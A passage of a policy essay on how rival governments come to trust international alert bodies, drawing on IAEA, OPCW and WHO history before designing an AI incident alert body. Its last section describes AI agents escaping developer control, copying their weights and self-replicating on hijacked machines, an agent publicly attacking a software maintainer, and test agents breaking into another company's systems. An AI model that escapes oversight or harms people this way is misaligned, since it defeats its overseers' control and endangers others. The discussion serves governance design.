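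Clark and colleagues point out that a state under inspection might want a less capable official. That could explain why Iran withdrew permission in September 2023 for about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in the country, which its safeguards agreement allowed it to do. Iran said it was responding to Western political pressure, and it may also have distrusted the inspectors' nationalities. Whatever the motive, a state that can reject inspectors one by one has some influence over how well they inspect.

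### The Douma report and its dissenters

Rules on contracts and loaned staff deal with outside pressure, but in the OPCW's dispute over Douma, the organization's own inspectors made the accusation of bias.

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that the Syrian government was attacking. Local rescue workers reported a chemical attack from the air. Syria and its ally Russia said rebels had staged it. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene, so the inspectors' findings were bound to embarrass one side or the other.

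The final report of March 2019 found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The inspectors' mandate did not let them say who. But they had examined two gas cylinders, one lying over a hole in a roof and the other on a bed. If the cylinders had fallen from the air, the Syrian government or its allies had almost certainly dropped them, because only they had aircraft over Douma.

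Ian Henderson, a South African engineer at the OPCW, had inspected the cylinders. In an internal assessment that leaked in May 2019, he wrote that someone had more probably placed both by hand. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the first draft report, had protested by email in June 2018 that managers were cutting important doubts, particularly that the victims' symptoms did not seem to match chlorine and that the traces of chlorinated chemicals were faint and might have had other sources. The managers then changed some of the wording, but he remained dissatisfied.

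The OPCW ordered an inquiry, which concluded in February 2020 that both men had broken confidentiality rules. The Director-General said that they were not whistle-blowers, only individuals who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. By his account, Henderson had not been a member of the fact-finding team, and Whelan had left in August 2018, before most of the analysis. The final report also relied on three outside engineering studies that Henderson had not seen. Both men disputed this description of their roles.

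These are good reasons to give the dissents less weight, but the inquiry was about leaks and did not examine whether Henderson was right about the cylinders. A sceptical government would have noticed that the OPCW had responded to a technical question with a disciplinary finding.

In January 2023, a separate OPCW team with the power to name those responsible gave a better answer, after studying 70 samples and 66 witness statements. It found no solid evidence for the theory that someone had staged the scene, and concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders and that the gas had killed 43 people. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that the authorities had forced them to deny the attack. On this evidence the dissenters were probably wrong about what happened, though Whelan's complaint about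 the editing could still be fair.

Neither group of governments acted as if it wanted to establish the facts. Russia brought residents of Douma to The Hague in April 2018 to say that there had been no attack, and in January 2020 it had Henderson address members of the Security Council by video. It treated two dissenting opinions as proof and rejected the work of everyone who disagreed with them. It also rejected the 2023 report, after voting against creating the team that wrote it. Western governments mostly called the controversy Russian disinformation. In October 2020, they and others blocked Russia's invited speaker, a former head of the OPCW, from addressing the Council about it.

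A leaked dissent is only weak evidence that a report is wrong. Suppose ten experts work on a report, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of disagreeing with its conclusion if it is right and a 40 per cent chance if it is wrong. At least one expert will then disagree with 65 per cent of correct conclusions and more than 99 per cent of wrong ones. The mere existence of a dissenter should therefore hardly change a reader's mind, though the reasons for the dissent might if the reader can see them alongside the reply.

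Publishing signed dissents would recreate the Appellate Body's problem, where governments could look for their own national's name. Leaving them unsigned may not help much, since *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity* shows that anonymity there hid little. A safer rule would require staff who write a finding to set out the strongest rival explanation and the measurements for and against it, regardless of who on the staff believes it. If the 2019 report had dealt with Henderson's calculations this way, the leak two months later would have revealed very little. Staff have no time to do this in an emergency alert, but they could publish the same material within days.

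### A head whom nobody vetoes

Member states can single out the head of a secretariat more easily than other staff. José Bustani, the Brazilian whom Western governments kept from addressing the UN Security Council in 2020, had earlier headed the OPCW. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. Two years later the United States accused him of mismanagement and called a vote, and the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organization, which could have led to inspections there and weakened the case for war. In 2003 an international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then the OPCW had a new head.

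The UN Secretary-General is safer once in office, but to be appointed, a candidate needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Suppose each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of blocking an inoffensive candidate, independently of the others. That candidate has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding a veto. If she has published a report that angers one of the five, raising its chance of blocking her to 50 per cent, her chance of avoiding a veto falls to 33 per cent. Even if the report pleases the other four so much that none would block her, her chance is 50 per cent, which is still lower than if she had not published it.

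The record partly supports this. In 1996 the United States alone vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the other 14 members of the Security Council supported. Mohamed ElBaradei had contradicted the United States on Iraq but kept his job as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2005, because no state has a veto there. In 1953, however, the great powers badly misjudged Dag Hammarskjöld, whom they accepted as a discreet civil servant.

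The race to succeed António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, has made this problem more acute. Rafael Grossi is a candidate while still heading the IAEA, so the governments that can block his appointment also read his reports on Iran and Ukraine. The Security Council has held ten secret polls. In some, the permanent members used red ballots, which showed how many of the five opposed each candidate but not which members did.

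| Candidate | Permanent members against, 16 October | 20 November | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | Not yet a candidate | 3 | 1 |

The October figures come from ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026), and most of the 20 November figures come from the Deccan Chronicle's *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026). In the latest poll, Grossi had seven votes in favour and eight against, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Grynspan led with eleven in favour and four against. As of 4 December, nobody had won, and diplomats were talking mainly about Grynspan and Nusseibeh.

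The polls can't show whether Grossi's reports lost him the job, or whether he softened them to get it. Grynspan runs the UN's trade and development body, which does no inspections, yet two permanent members oppose her as well. American officials have said that none of the candidates is ideal, and many governments want a woman to hold the post for the first time.

Grossi's conduct is not clear evidence of ambition either, though Iran suspects it. He was just as guarded about Zaporizhzhia three years before he became a candidate. The great powers wanted opposite things from him on Iran, so no wording could have pleased them all. But nobody outside his office can rule out ambition, and his decision to run gives any government that wants to dismiss his next report a motive to cite.

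### Single terms and other jobs

The most common proposal is a single, longer term, such as seven years for the Secretary-General. A head who cannot be reappointed has no reason to court votes for a second term. The European Court of Human Rights has given its judges single nine-year terms since 2010. The WTO working paper notes that, before then, governments in Bulgaria, Moldova and Slovakia had failed to reappoint judges who ruled against them.

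Limiting heads to a single term would not have dealt with Grossi's case, because he was not asking for another term in Vienna. It could make matters worse, since every head would leave office needing another job. In August 2017 Hyun Chong Kim, a South Korean judge, left the Appellate Body with immediate effect instead of giving the usual 90 days' notice. Arias records that he became his country's trade minister three days later. There is no sign that Kim had favoured Korea, but any country that had lost a case to it would have wondered whether he had.

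The UN recognised this danger in 1946, when the General Assembly advised governments not to offer a retiring Secretary-General, at least immediately, any post in which his confidential knowledge might embarrass other members, and advised him not to accept one. This advice is not binding, and it does not cover a move from one international body to another. When the current race opened, the UN asked candidates who held UN posts to consider suspending their work during the campaign, but Grossi stayed in office.

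Suspension would in any case suit an emergency body badly, because an acting head would have been in charge for the whole campaign, which has lasted more than a year. A firmer rule would make the head resign before seeking any other national or international office, and wait perhaps two years before taking one. The body could pay a salary for those two years. Some able people would still refuse the job, especially those in mid-career, and a government willing to wait could still promise the head a later post. But that promise would probably influence the head much less than the offer of a post next month, since the government might change during the two years.

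A long single term also keeps a bad head in office longer, so members need a way to remove one. Bustani's case suggests that a tribunal should examine the charges before members vote, because a ruling a year later comes too late to protect the head.

None of these rules helps if the members cannot agree on a head. After Hammarskjöld's death they took more than six weeks to appoint an acting successor, partly because Moscow still wanted three heads. The Charter does not say what happens if the Security Council fails to agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect one of the UN's under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker from January. But Article 99 gives the Secretary-General, by title, the power to warn the Council, so a government that disliked a caretaker's warning could argue that the caretaker had no right to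 give it.

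## Votes on governing boards and sources of money

Member states still control a secretariat after choosing its head, because they fund it and vote in its governing body. Reformers who want an organization to look impartial often start by dividing seats and fees more evenly. An even division of seats makes it harder for one camp to push a decision through, but it does not make the staff's findings more accurate.

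### How the IAEA fills its 35 seats

The IAEA's Statute provides two routes onto the Board of Governors. In one, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology each year. If any of eight world regions has no member among those ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. That makes 13 designated seats, and mostly the same countries hold them every year.

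The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects the other 22 board members for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Africa and Western Europe four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and South-East Asia and the Far East one each. The remaining two seats move between regions. Elected members must step down after a term, but designated ones can stay indefinitely.

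States with advanced nuclear industries bring expertise, and they would probably ignore a Board that excluded them. But they keep their seats however they behave. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU calls it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, continues to violate another member's sovereignty, but acknowledges that the Statute allows the designation. Iran also objects to the arrangement, but it criticizes the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states.

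*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seventy years of argument over these seats. In February 1961, four months after Khrushchev's speech in New York, Soviet delegates in Vienna wanted to divide the Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states. They complained that the West had an automatic majority, but they never formally proposed the change.

Developing countries have complained more about the number of seats. The Board had 23 seats for the Agency's 60 members in 1957 and has 35 for about 180 now. In 1988 a working group tried six formulas for allocating seats, including ones based on population, nuclear power capacity and fees paid, and reported "the futility of adopting any single factor".

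Twelve members belong to no regional group, so they cannot stand for election. The secretariat cannot assign them to one, because each group chooses its own members. Kazakhstan spent more than 30 years looking for one before the Far East group admitted it in 2025.

WHO's Executive Board has 34 members and reserves no seats for medically advanced countries. The World Health Assembly, which includes all member states, elects countries to the Board by region for three years, and each elected country sends someone qualified in health. It matters more for alerts that the IAEA's Board votes on whether a state has broken its obligations, whereas at WHO the Director-General, not the Board, decides whether an outbreak is an emergency. A government that distrusts WHO's Board therefore has less reason to discount WHO's alerts.

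### Majority votes and consensus

The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a majority of those who vote yes or no. Abstentions do not count, so the June 2025 finding against Iran passed easily by 19 votes to 3, although 19 is barely more than half the Board. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so 12 members can block it if everyone votes. In 1985 Belgium said that no reform of the Board had any chance unless it preserved a "blocking third".

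Voting is usually faster than seeking consensus. In 1970 the Board could not agree on how to enlarge itself, so it sent five rival texts to the General Conference, which adopted one by 54 votes to 9. When members took up the question again in 1977, they sought consensus and took 22 years to agree on a new text.

That text is still not in force, because two thirds of all members must also accept it. Mayhew reports that 68 of the 120 members needed had done so by 2025. Only eight of those had accepted it since 2017. At that rate, the remaining 52 acceptances would take about another 50 years, even if the Agency admitted no new members.

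Majority voting can cause problems later. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Geneva disarmament conference, which works by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within weeks by 158 votes to 3. India has never signed the treaty, which cannot enter into force unless India ratifies it.

When members decide by consensus, none of them formally loses, but they may agree only on something vague. In May 2026 WHO's members were divided over whether Argentina had the right to leave. A former WHO lawyer told Health Policy Watch that one draft decision intentionally left the matter ambiguous (*World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*). Ambiguity that diplomats can tolerate in a decision about membership would make a warning about a reactor nearly useless.

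For Kazakhstan, the IAEA's members used a method in between, a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for its own ballot, separate from that of Kyrgyzstan, which was applying at the same time. This was possibly so that any country that wanted to keep Kazakhstan out would have to say so fairly openly. A government that would let a negotiation drag on may hesitate to be the only one to object.

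When a board has equal numbers from two rival camps, the members outside both camps decide the vote. Suppose a 35-member board has 12 friends of one power, 12 friends of its rival and 11 members attached to neither. If everyone votes, an accusation against either power needs 18 votes, so the accusing side must win over at least six of the 11. Many of those governments will have no satellites or laboratories to check the evidence, and they may depend on one of the two powers for loans or trade. The result may be less partisan than the vote of a packed board, but not necessarily better informed.

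### Balanced voters and balanced experts

If each of two camps on the IAEA's Board would vote the same way whatever the inspectors had found, an outsider can learn nothing about the facts from their votes. A government's vote against a friend is more informative. When the Board voted in 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, Russia's and China's votes in favor were better evidence that the case was strong than the American vote was.

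A balance of experts from rival countries can improve a finding, because they may know different things about a reactor design and each has a reason to look for mistakes that favour the other's country. Adding one vote for each country on a board can change only whether the finding passes.

The IAEA's Statute allots Board seats by region and level of nuclear technology, but it requires the Director General to hire staff first for competence and integrity and only then for geographical spread. Redistributing votes may do little to increase trust, since the Potsdam survey found no clear link between a country's voting share and its officials' suspicions of bias.

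### Fees and gifts

Assessed contributions are the fees that every member must pay. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, the UN calculates each country's share mainly from the size of its economy. The IAEA follows the same principles. A secretariat can spend this money on anything in its agreed budget, but it must spend earmarked contributions on what the donor chose.

Membership fees provide most of the IAEA's funding. Its regular budget has been a little over €400 million a year, of which the United States pays about a quarter, the largest share, and China pays the second largest. Fees cover most of the cost of inspections, but from 2014 the Agency also asked members for voluntary contributions to pay for extra monitoring in Iran, so Iran's accusers could help fund that monitoring.

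WHO relies far more on gifts. Fees were expected to supply 19 per cent of the money for its main programmes in 2024 and 2025, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). Gifts without conditions supplied another 9 per cent, and overhead charges on other gifts 14 per cent. The remaining 58 per cent came from gifts for specified purposes. Ten contributors provided 60 per cent of the total.

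The American exit reduced WHO's income from both fees and gifts. WHO cut its two-year forecast of fees from $1,148 million to $887 million, and lost $259 million in American gifts that it had not yet spent. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that WHO reduced its main budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 per cent, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. Its emergency contingency fund, which pays for the first days of a response, had fallen below $20 million, against a target of $100 million.

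Members of the IAEA and WHO normally lose their vote when they fall two years behind with their fees. This is a weak sanction against a large contributor. A state with a 25 per cent share could owe the IAEA almost half of its annual budget before losing its vote, and a state that has withdrawn may not want a vote. Health Policy Watch reported that the United States owed WHO about $280 million in fees for 2024 and 2025, about twice the debt that the Associated Press had reported in January. The governments that have lost their votes at WHO are mostly poor or at war, such as Somalia, Sudan and Yemen.

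Leaving has also cost countries little money in the past. Seven Soviet-bloc countries left WHO in 1949 and 1950. WHO called them "inactive members" and later let them return for a fraction of what they owed.

### The plan to raise WHO's fees

In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their membership fees in steps so that the fees cover half of its core budget by 2030–31. Fees covered only 16 per cent of the approved budget in 2020–21, according to WHO. Members have since approved two rises of 20 per cent each and are due to decide on the next in May 2027.

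Estimates of the share of WHO's budget covered by membership fees vary widely. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, put it at 40 per cent, but the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* put it at 17 per cent a year later. WHO's own fee calculations, reported in Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*, give a third figure. Members other than the United States were due to pay $537 million in 2026, and twice that sum is about 26 per cent of the $4.2 billion two-year budget.

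On that figure, two more rises of 20 per cent would bring the share to only about 37 per cent. Members would have to raise fees by about 40 per cent twice to cover half of an unchanged budget. China was already resisting the last increase in early 2025. Some governments also pay late or not at all, and WHO collected only 70 per cent of its fees for 2025.

### Buying programmes

A donor can influence an international body by paying for work that the donor favors, by threatening to stop paying, or by appearing to control the body.

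Earmarking can leave some of WHO's work short of money while other work has a surplus. By March 2025 its disease and health-systems programmes, which attract most of the earmarked gifts, had 108 per cent of their approved budget, including money that WHO still expected. Its work on health emergencies had only 62 per cent. Moving the programmes' $154 million surplus would have closed a third of the $462 million gap in emergency funding, but WHO could not move money that donors had earmarked.

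Those figures understate the effect, because WHO had already used its unrestricted money to help the neglected programmes. About 30 per cent of the funds for emergency work were unrestricted, and without them that work would have had little more than 40 per cent of its budget. Donors evidently prefer to fund responses rather than warnings. They gave more than $1.5 billion for operations in crises already under way, while detecting outbreaks quickly and preparing countries for them were among the worst-funded tasks in the organization.

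A paper on the Gates Foundation's gifts to WHO similarly found that activities donors favour get more money than they need and others get too little, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. The activities the foundation favours include polio eradication. These budget comparisons cannot show exactly what WHO would have done with unrestricted money, and they do not show that a donor has changed a finding.

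A government that chooses which of an alert body's programmes to fund can skew its record even if the body's staff are honest, just as intelligence supplied by one side can skew what honest inspectors find. For example, the government could pay for ten sensors near its rival's border and none near its own.

### Threatening to stop paying

In 1985 the US Congress ordered a cut in American payments to the UN, from 25 per cent of the budget to 20, unless large contributors got more votes on spending. The General Assembly did not give them more votes, but a year later it agreed to seek consensus on the size of the budget, which in practice gave the United States something close to a veto.

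In September 2025 Iran, Russia and China proposed an IAEA resolution about attacks on nuclear sites, then withdrew it under American pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that Washington had said it might cut its funding to the Agency. The pressure affected governments rather than the inspectors, but it stopped the Agency's members from taking a position that Iran badly wanted.

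Threats to withhold money do not always change votes. American law barred payments to any UN body that admitted Palestine as a full member, but UNESCO's members admitted it in 2011 by 107 votes to 14. UNESCO lost the American contribution, which was 22 per cent of its budget, and the United States did not return until 2023.

### Appearing to own the body

The third kind of influence requires no pressure, since a government may suspect a secretariat simply because a rival pays so much of its budget. In a paper for its members, WHO treated this as a question of "perception of impartiality" and said it must be able to act without worrying about where its money comes from.

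WHO now has an indicator of impartiality. The People's Health Movement, a campaign group, complains in *EB156 Item 23.1 Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* that the indicator actually measures how much of WHO's money comes from a few donors. That criticism is fair, because a body with one large donor may be more impartial than one with 50 small donors. But a suspicious government can see a body's accounts more easily than its staff's motives.

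The American exit from WHO has left Washington worse off by its own standards, because it made China the largest fee-payer to an organization that Washington had accused of serving Beijing. China's share of WHO's fees is about 20 per cent, or about a quarter of what is left if the United States pays nothing. UNMOVIC was funded by oil revenue, but few other bodies will find a source of money as independent.

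### When a 25 per cent payer leaves

Suppose an alert body spends $100 million a year, of which one state pays $25 million and no other state pays more than 10 per cent. The largest payer then leaves because it dislikes an alert. The table compares three protections members could have arranged beforehand.

| Protection | Cost beforehand | Yearly gap after the exit | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
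| None | Nothing | $25 million | Pay a third more, or accept cuts |
| Reserve of one year's spending | $100 million | $25 million | Nothing for four years, then the same |
| Cap of 10 per cent on any state's share | Others pay $15 million more every year | $10 million | Pay 11 per cent more |
| Endowment paying out 4 per cent a year | $625 million | None, if investments hold up | Nothing |

The reserve would last four years, the length of an American presidential term, and the next president might reverse a withdrawal, as Joe Biden did with WHO in 2021. It would not have lasted through the 12 years that UNESCO went without American money. Members would also need 20 years to build it up with a 5 per cent surcharge on fees, and they would be tempted to spend it on ordinary shortfalls.

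A cap leaves the large payer with less money to withhold, which weakens any threat to do so. If that member leaves, the others together pay $100 million with or without a cap, but with a cap they start paying most of the increase earlier.

In 1985 Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, suggested that no country should pay more than 10 per cent of the UN's budget, so that the UN would depend less on any one country. The UN's ceiling is 22 per cent, which it adopted in 2000, mainly because the United States wanted to pay less. A low cap costs the other members more when there are two large economies. If two states had been paying 25 and 20 per cent of a $100 million budget, capping both at 10 per cent would raise everyone else's combined bill from $55 million to $80 million, or by 45 per cent.

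An endowment protects the budget best, but it would cost as much as 25 years of the departing state's fees. If its investments fell by 30 per cent, the same payout rate would yield $17.5 million instead of $25 million. A government could also freeze any part of the fund held in its banks. Members who no longer approved the money each year would find it harder to discipline a careless secretariat.

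A cap combined with a reserve is probably the best choice most bodies can afford. With the 10 per cent cap, the same $100 million reserve would cover the departing state's share for ten years instead of four. Neither the cap nor the reserve would replace the state's sensors or its permission to inspect sites on its territory.

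## Designing an AI alert body that rivals would believe

A cap on fees and a reserve could keep an alert body open after a quarrel, but it would still need evidence about dangerous AI to report. A few companies, mainly American and Chinese, hold most of this evidence, and their governments regard each other as competitors.

### How AI differs from reactors and viruses

Other countries can detect radiation that drifts across their borders, and any good hospital can test a patient for a virus, but an AI model that has begun to deceive its developer may leave traces only in that developer's own records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies. If so, an alert body would know which companies held the evidence but would have difficulty getting it. Gomez,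 Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, use the term "detection asymmetry" for the problem that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them.

Governments often have to ask AI companies what they are finding in their research. In November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in theirs, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office.

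Most of the people who could interpret the evidence work for the same few companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the leading developers have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. An analyst who works for one developer, or owns its shares, may gain from an alert about another. But with so few developers, a rule against using competitors' staff would exclude almost everyone who understands the newest models. The body could hire people who have left the industry and sold their shares, and question current employees as witnesses, but its own staff's knowledge would go out of date rather quickly.

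An alert can also reveal secrets. The records that prove an agent escaped may contain customers' data, and an account of how it escaped would help others use the same method. If the agent has copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a list of the computers it has reached would show a rival where it could get the model for free.

A false alarm about a disease reduces a country's trade somewhat, whereas one about an AI model could set the country back in a race. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Washington could tolerate a needless one-week stop, which would use up about 4 per cent of that lead. But six such stops in a year, all on the American side, would use up nearly a quarter of it, and Washington would suspect that the pattern was intentional.

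### Deciding what deserves an alert

Gomez and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to define an international AI emergency. Their framework has eight criteria that an official applies in order, and they tested it against the rules in force in April 2026.

The first two questions in assessing an AI incident are whether AI helped cause it and whether the rules cover it. Under the third, an incident requires an immediate international response, even if nobody has been harmed, when a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, weights have leaked, or a developer has lost control. The remaining questions cover links with earlier incidents, severe harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. An incident can lead to a coordinated international response, a notice to inform other governments, or no action.

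The researchers tried this on ten incidents, most of them real and well documented. Five led to a coordinated response, two to a notice and three to no action. In the case closest to an escaped agent, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody has identified its operator or the model it used. The case led only to a notice, which was probably right for a single agent, but a rule about "loss of control" would need to specify how much control a developer must lose for it to apply.

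The researchers applied their own criteria, and they admit that other assessors might have judged differently. A Chinese official would also notice that the states behind the escalated incidents are China and Russia, the named AI companies are American, and no incident on the list involves a failure at a named Chinese developer. This is probably because most of the cases come from a public database of disclosed incidents.

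Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and because WHO's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Leaving it out is sensible for speed, but a rival would want to know the intent more than anything else.

Existing rules are slow, giving developers a day or more to report serious incidents to their own authorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the deadlines. California allows 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. If an escaped agent doubled its copies every six hours unchecked, there would be 16 times as many after one day, 256 times after two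 and 4,096 times after three.

Chinese officials have also been preparing for AI emergencies. The national emergency plan issued in February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in April Xi Jinping called for AI early warning and emergency response systems. A Chinese standards committee has since published guidelines that sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels. Its separate safety framework lists loss of control as a risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a partner have proposed "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross.

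Zhang and colleagues caution that most Chinese rules still cover content and ordinary security rather than catastrophe. DeepSeek, a leading developer, has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves but has not published the results. Still, Chinese and American rules now both treat loss of control as a danger, so a shared threshold is at least imaginable.

### Deciding who tells whom, and who checks

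In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House called them "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. By 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

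A channel for rival governments to report AI accidents to each other would be useful. A government that admits an accident at one of its own companies embarrasses itself, so its rival has good reason to believe it. But the absence of a report would reassure nobody, because a government can choose not to report an accident.

Another proposal would involve more countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher, recommends contact points in each country, criteria for escalation, deadlines for replies and joint exercises. Of the 24 countries it assessed, only seven had fairly stable arrangements for sharing risk information across borders and holding exercises, and only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. People from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, so the idea has some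 support in Chinese industry, though the report does not represent any government's position.

Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Under it, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check on them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which will draft standards for discussion, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Beijing may ask why a British agency should draft the standards. Burnham's announcement mentions conversations with the heads of three developers, none of them Chinese.

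The proposals differ most on inspection. Belfield suggested an agency modelled on the IAEA that would grow out of a network of safety institutes in the United States and allied countries. A companion treaty would let only countries with certified rules import the most advanced chips. A bad finding could then cut China off from these chips, which would give it a strong reason to hide an accident.

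Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would start instead with the two rivals, the United States and China. It aims to halt work towards superintelligence. They concede there is no political will for that, but some of the treaty's provisions would suit an alert body. The two powers would form a council, jointly appoint the head of a technical staff, and fund the staff through assessed contributions. The staff would pass everything they learned to both powers, unfiltered, and each power would also run its own verification. Inspectors would need the approval of both the inspected state and the state that had asked for the inspection.

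The draft's rules for sharing information are better than its rules for handling accusations. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both council members, so either could block a search of its own laboratory. The head would serve four years and need both powers' consent for a second term. The body would have only two paying members at first, so it might lose half its budget if one left.

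### An escaped agent from an American developer

Suppose an AI agent has copied its model's weights out of its developer's data centre and is running on rented and hijacked computers in a dozen countries. Its operator cannot stop it, and the number of copies doubles every six hours. A cloud company in Singapore notices and tells an alert body that both the United States and China belong to. Part of this happened in the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

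The staff first have to decide whether an event is an emergency. Their published threshold might be that copies of an AI system are running in at least two countries on machines its operator can't shut down, and that two unconnected sources confirm it. The Chinese government could then check that the body had followed its own rule. An American, a Chinese and a Brazilian analyst would examine the traces separately before comparing their findings. They will probably use AI to read the records, and should use at least one American and one Chinese model, since each government would distrust a model made in the other's country.

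They trace the weights to an American developer. Beijing will readily believe that an American company has lost control of a model, and it can search Chinese networks for the same traces. It is more likely to doubt that the escape was an accident.

A Chinese official might think it 20 per cent likely that an American agency released the AI agent on purpose. A message from Washington calling it an accident should not change her mind, because Washington would say that either way, but the pattern of infections might. If American computers would be hit this heavily in 60 per cent of accidental escapes but only 10 per cent of planned attacks, her estimate falls to 4 per cent. The alert should therefore list the number of infected machines in each country and give each government a way to check its own figure.

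The Chinese government will also ask how long the US government has known. If the developer told the White House a day before anyone else, US agencies had an extra day to protect themselves. The alert body can't prevent that, but it can send its alert to every government in the same minute and state in it when it received each piece of evidence.

Washington has different worries, and it has to act first because the developer is in California. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured tone, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In the earlier example, an alert from a fully trusted body is 18 times as likely in a real emergency as in a quiet period. That alert would leave an official who first thought such an escape 1 per cent likely only 15 per cent sure it had happened, but one who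 started at 10 per cent would be about 67 per cent sure. A more balanced staff cannot close that gap, though finding the agent on an American government computer probably would.

American officials may also see the alarm as an excuse to stop American research. The body should therefore issue its finding separately from its advice. The Ebola outbreak of 2026 suggests this could work, because Washington accepted WHO's alert even though it rejected the travel recommendations. In the finding, staff would state where the agent is, how fast it is spreading and how sure they are. In a second document, they could recommend blocking certain accounts or pausing a training run, and Washington could challenge that advice without disputing the facts.

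The American worry that is hardest to address is that Chinese officials who remove the agent from Chinese machines will keep a copy of the weights. The body could give each government a list of the machines on its own territory only, so that the body would at least not be directing one country to another's copies. It could not prove that a government had deleted its copies, and I doubt that any rule would make that possible.

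### The same agent from a Chinese developer

If the developer were Chinese instead of American, Washington would readily believe that the company had lost control, but it would suspect the staff of going easy on Beijing to keep Chinese data flowing, as WHO did in January 2020. A fixed timetable, the same for American and Chinese developers, would help. The staff would ask the developer and its government for records, give them two hours to reply, and print the times of the request and the reply in the alert. If no reply came by then, they would issue the alert without it.

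If records do arrive, Washington may suspect that Chinese officials have edited them. The body can compare them with traces from machines in other countries. It would also help if every developer had given the body a digital fingerprint of its model's weights before any incident. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights file that changes if the file changes but doesn't reveal its contents. Anyone who captured a copy of the agent could repeat the calculation and compare the results. If the agent had compressed or retrained its copy, the fingerprints wouldn't match, and analysts would have to compare the two models' answers instead, which is less certain.

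Beijing would complain, as Iran did, that the evidence came from its enemies. Large American companies run much of the world's cloud computing, and American intelligence agencies might have supplied the first tip. The body should not accuse anyone on evidence they cannot examine. It can withhold an informant's name, but it should show Beijing the traces themselves and say which came from a government.

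The word "traced" could also mislead. Many Chinese models have weights that anyone can download, and if this were one of them, the operator might have no connection to China. In the alert, the staff should identify the model, the operator and the location of the machines separately, and state which of these they do not know. Given the Douma dispute, they should also include the best alternative explanation, such as a criminal gang controlling the copies manually.

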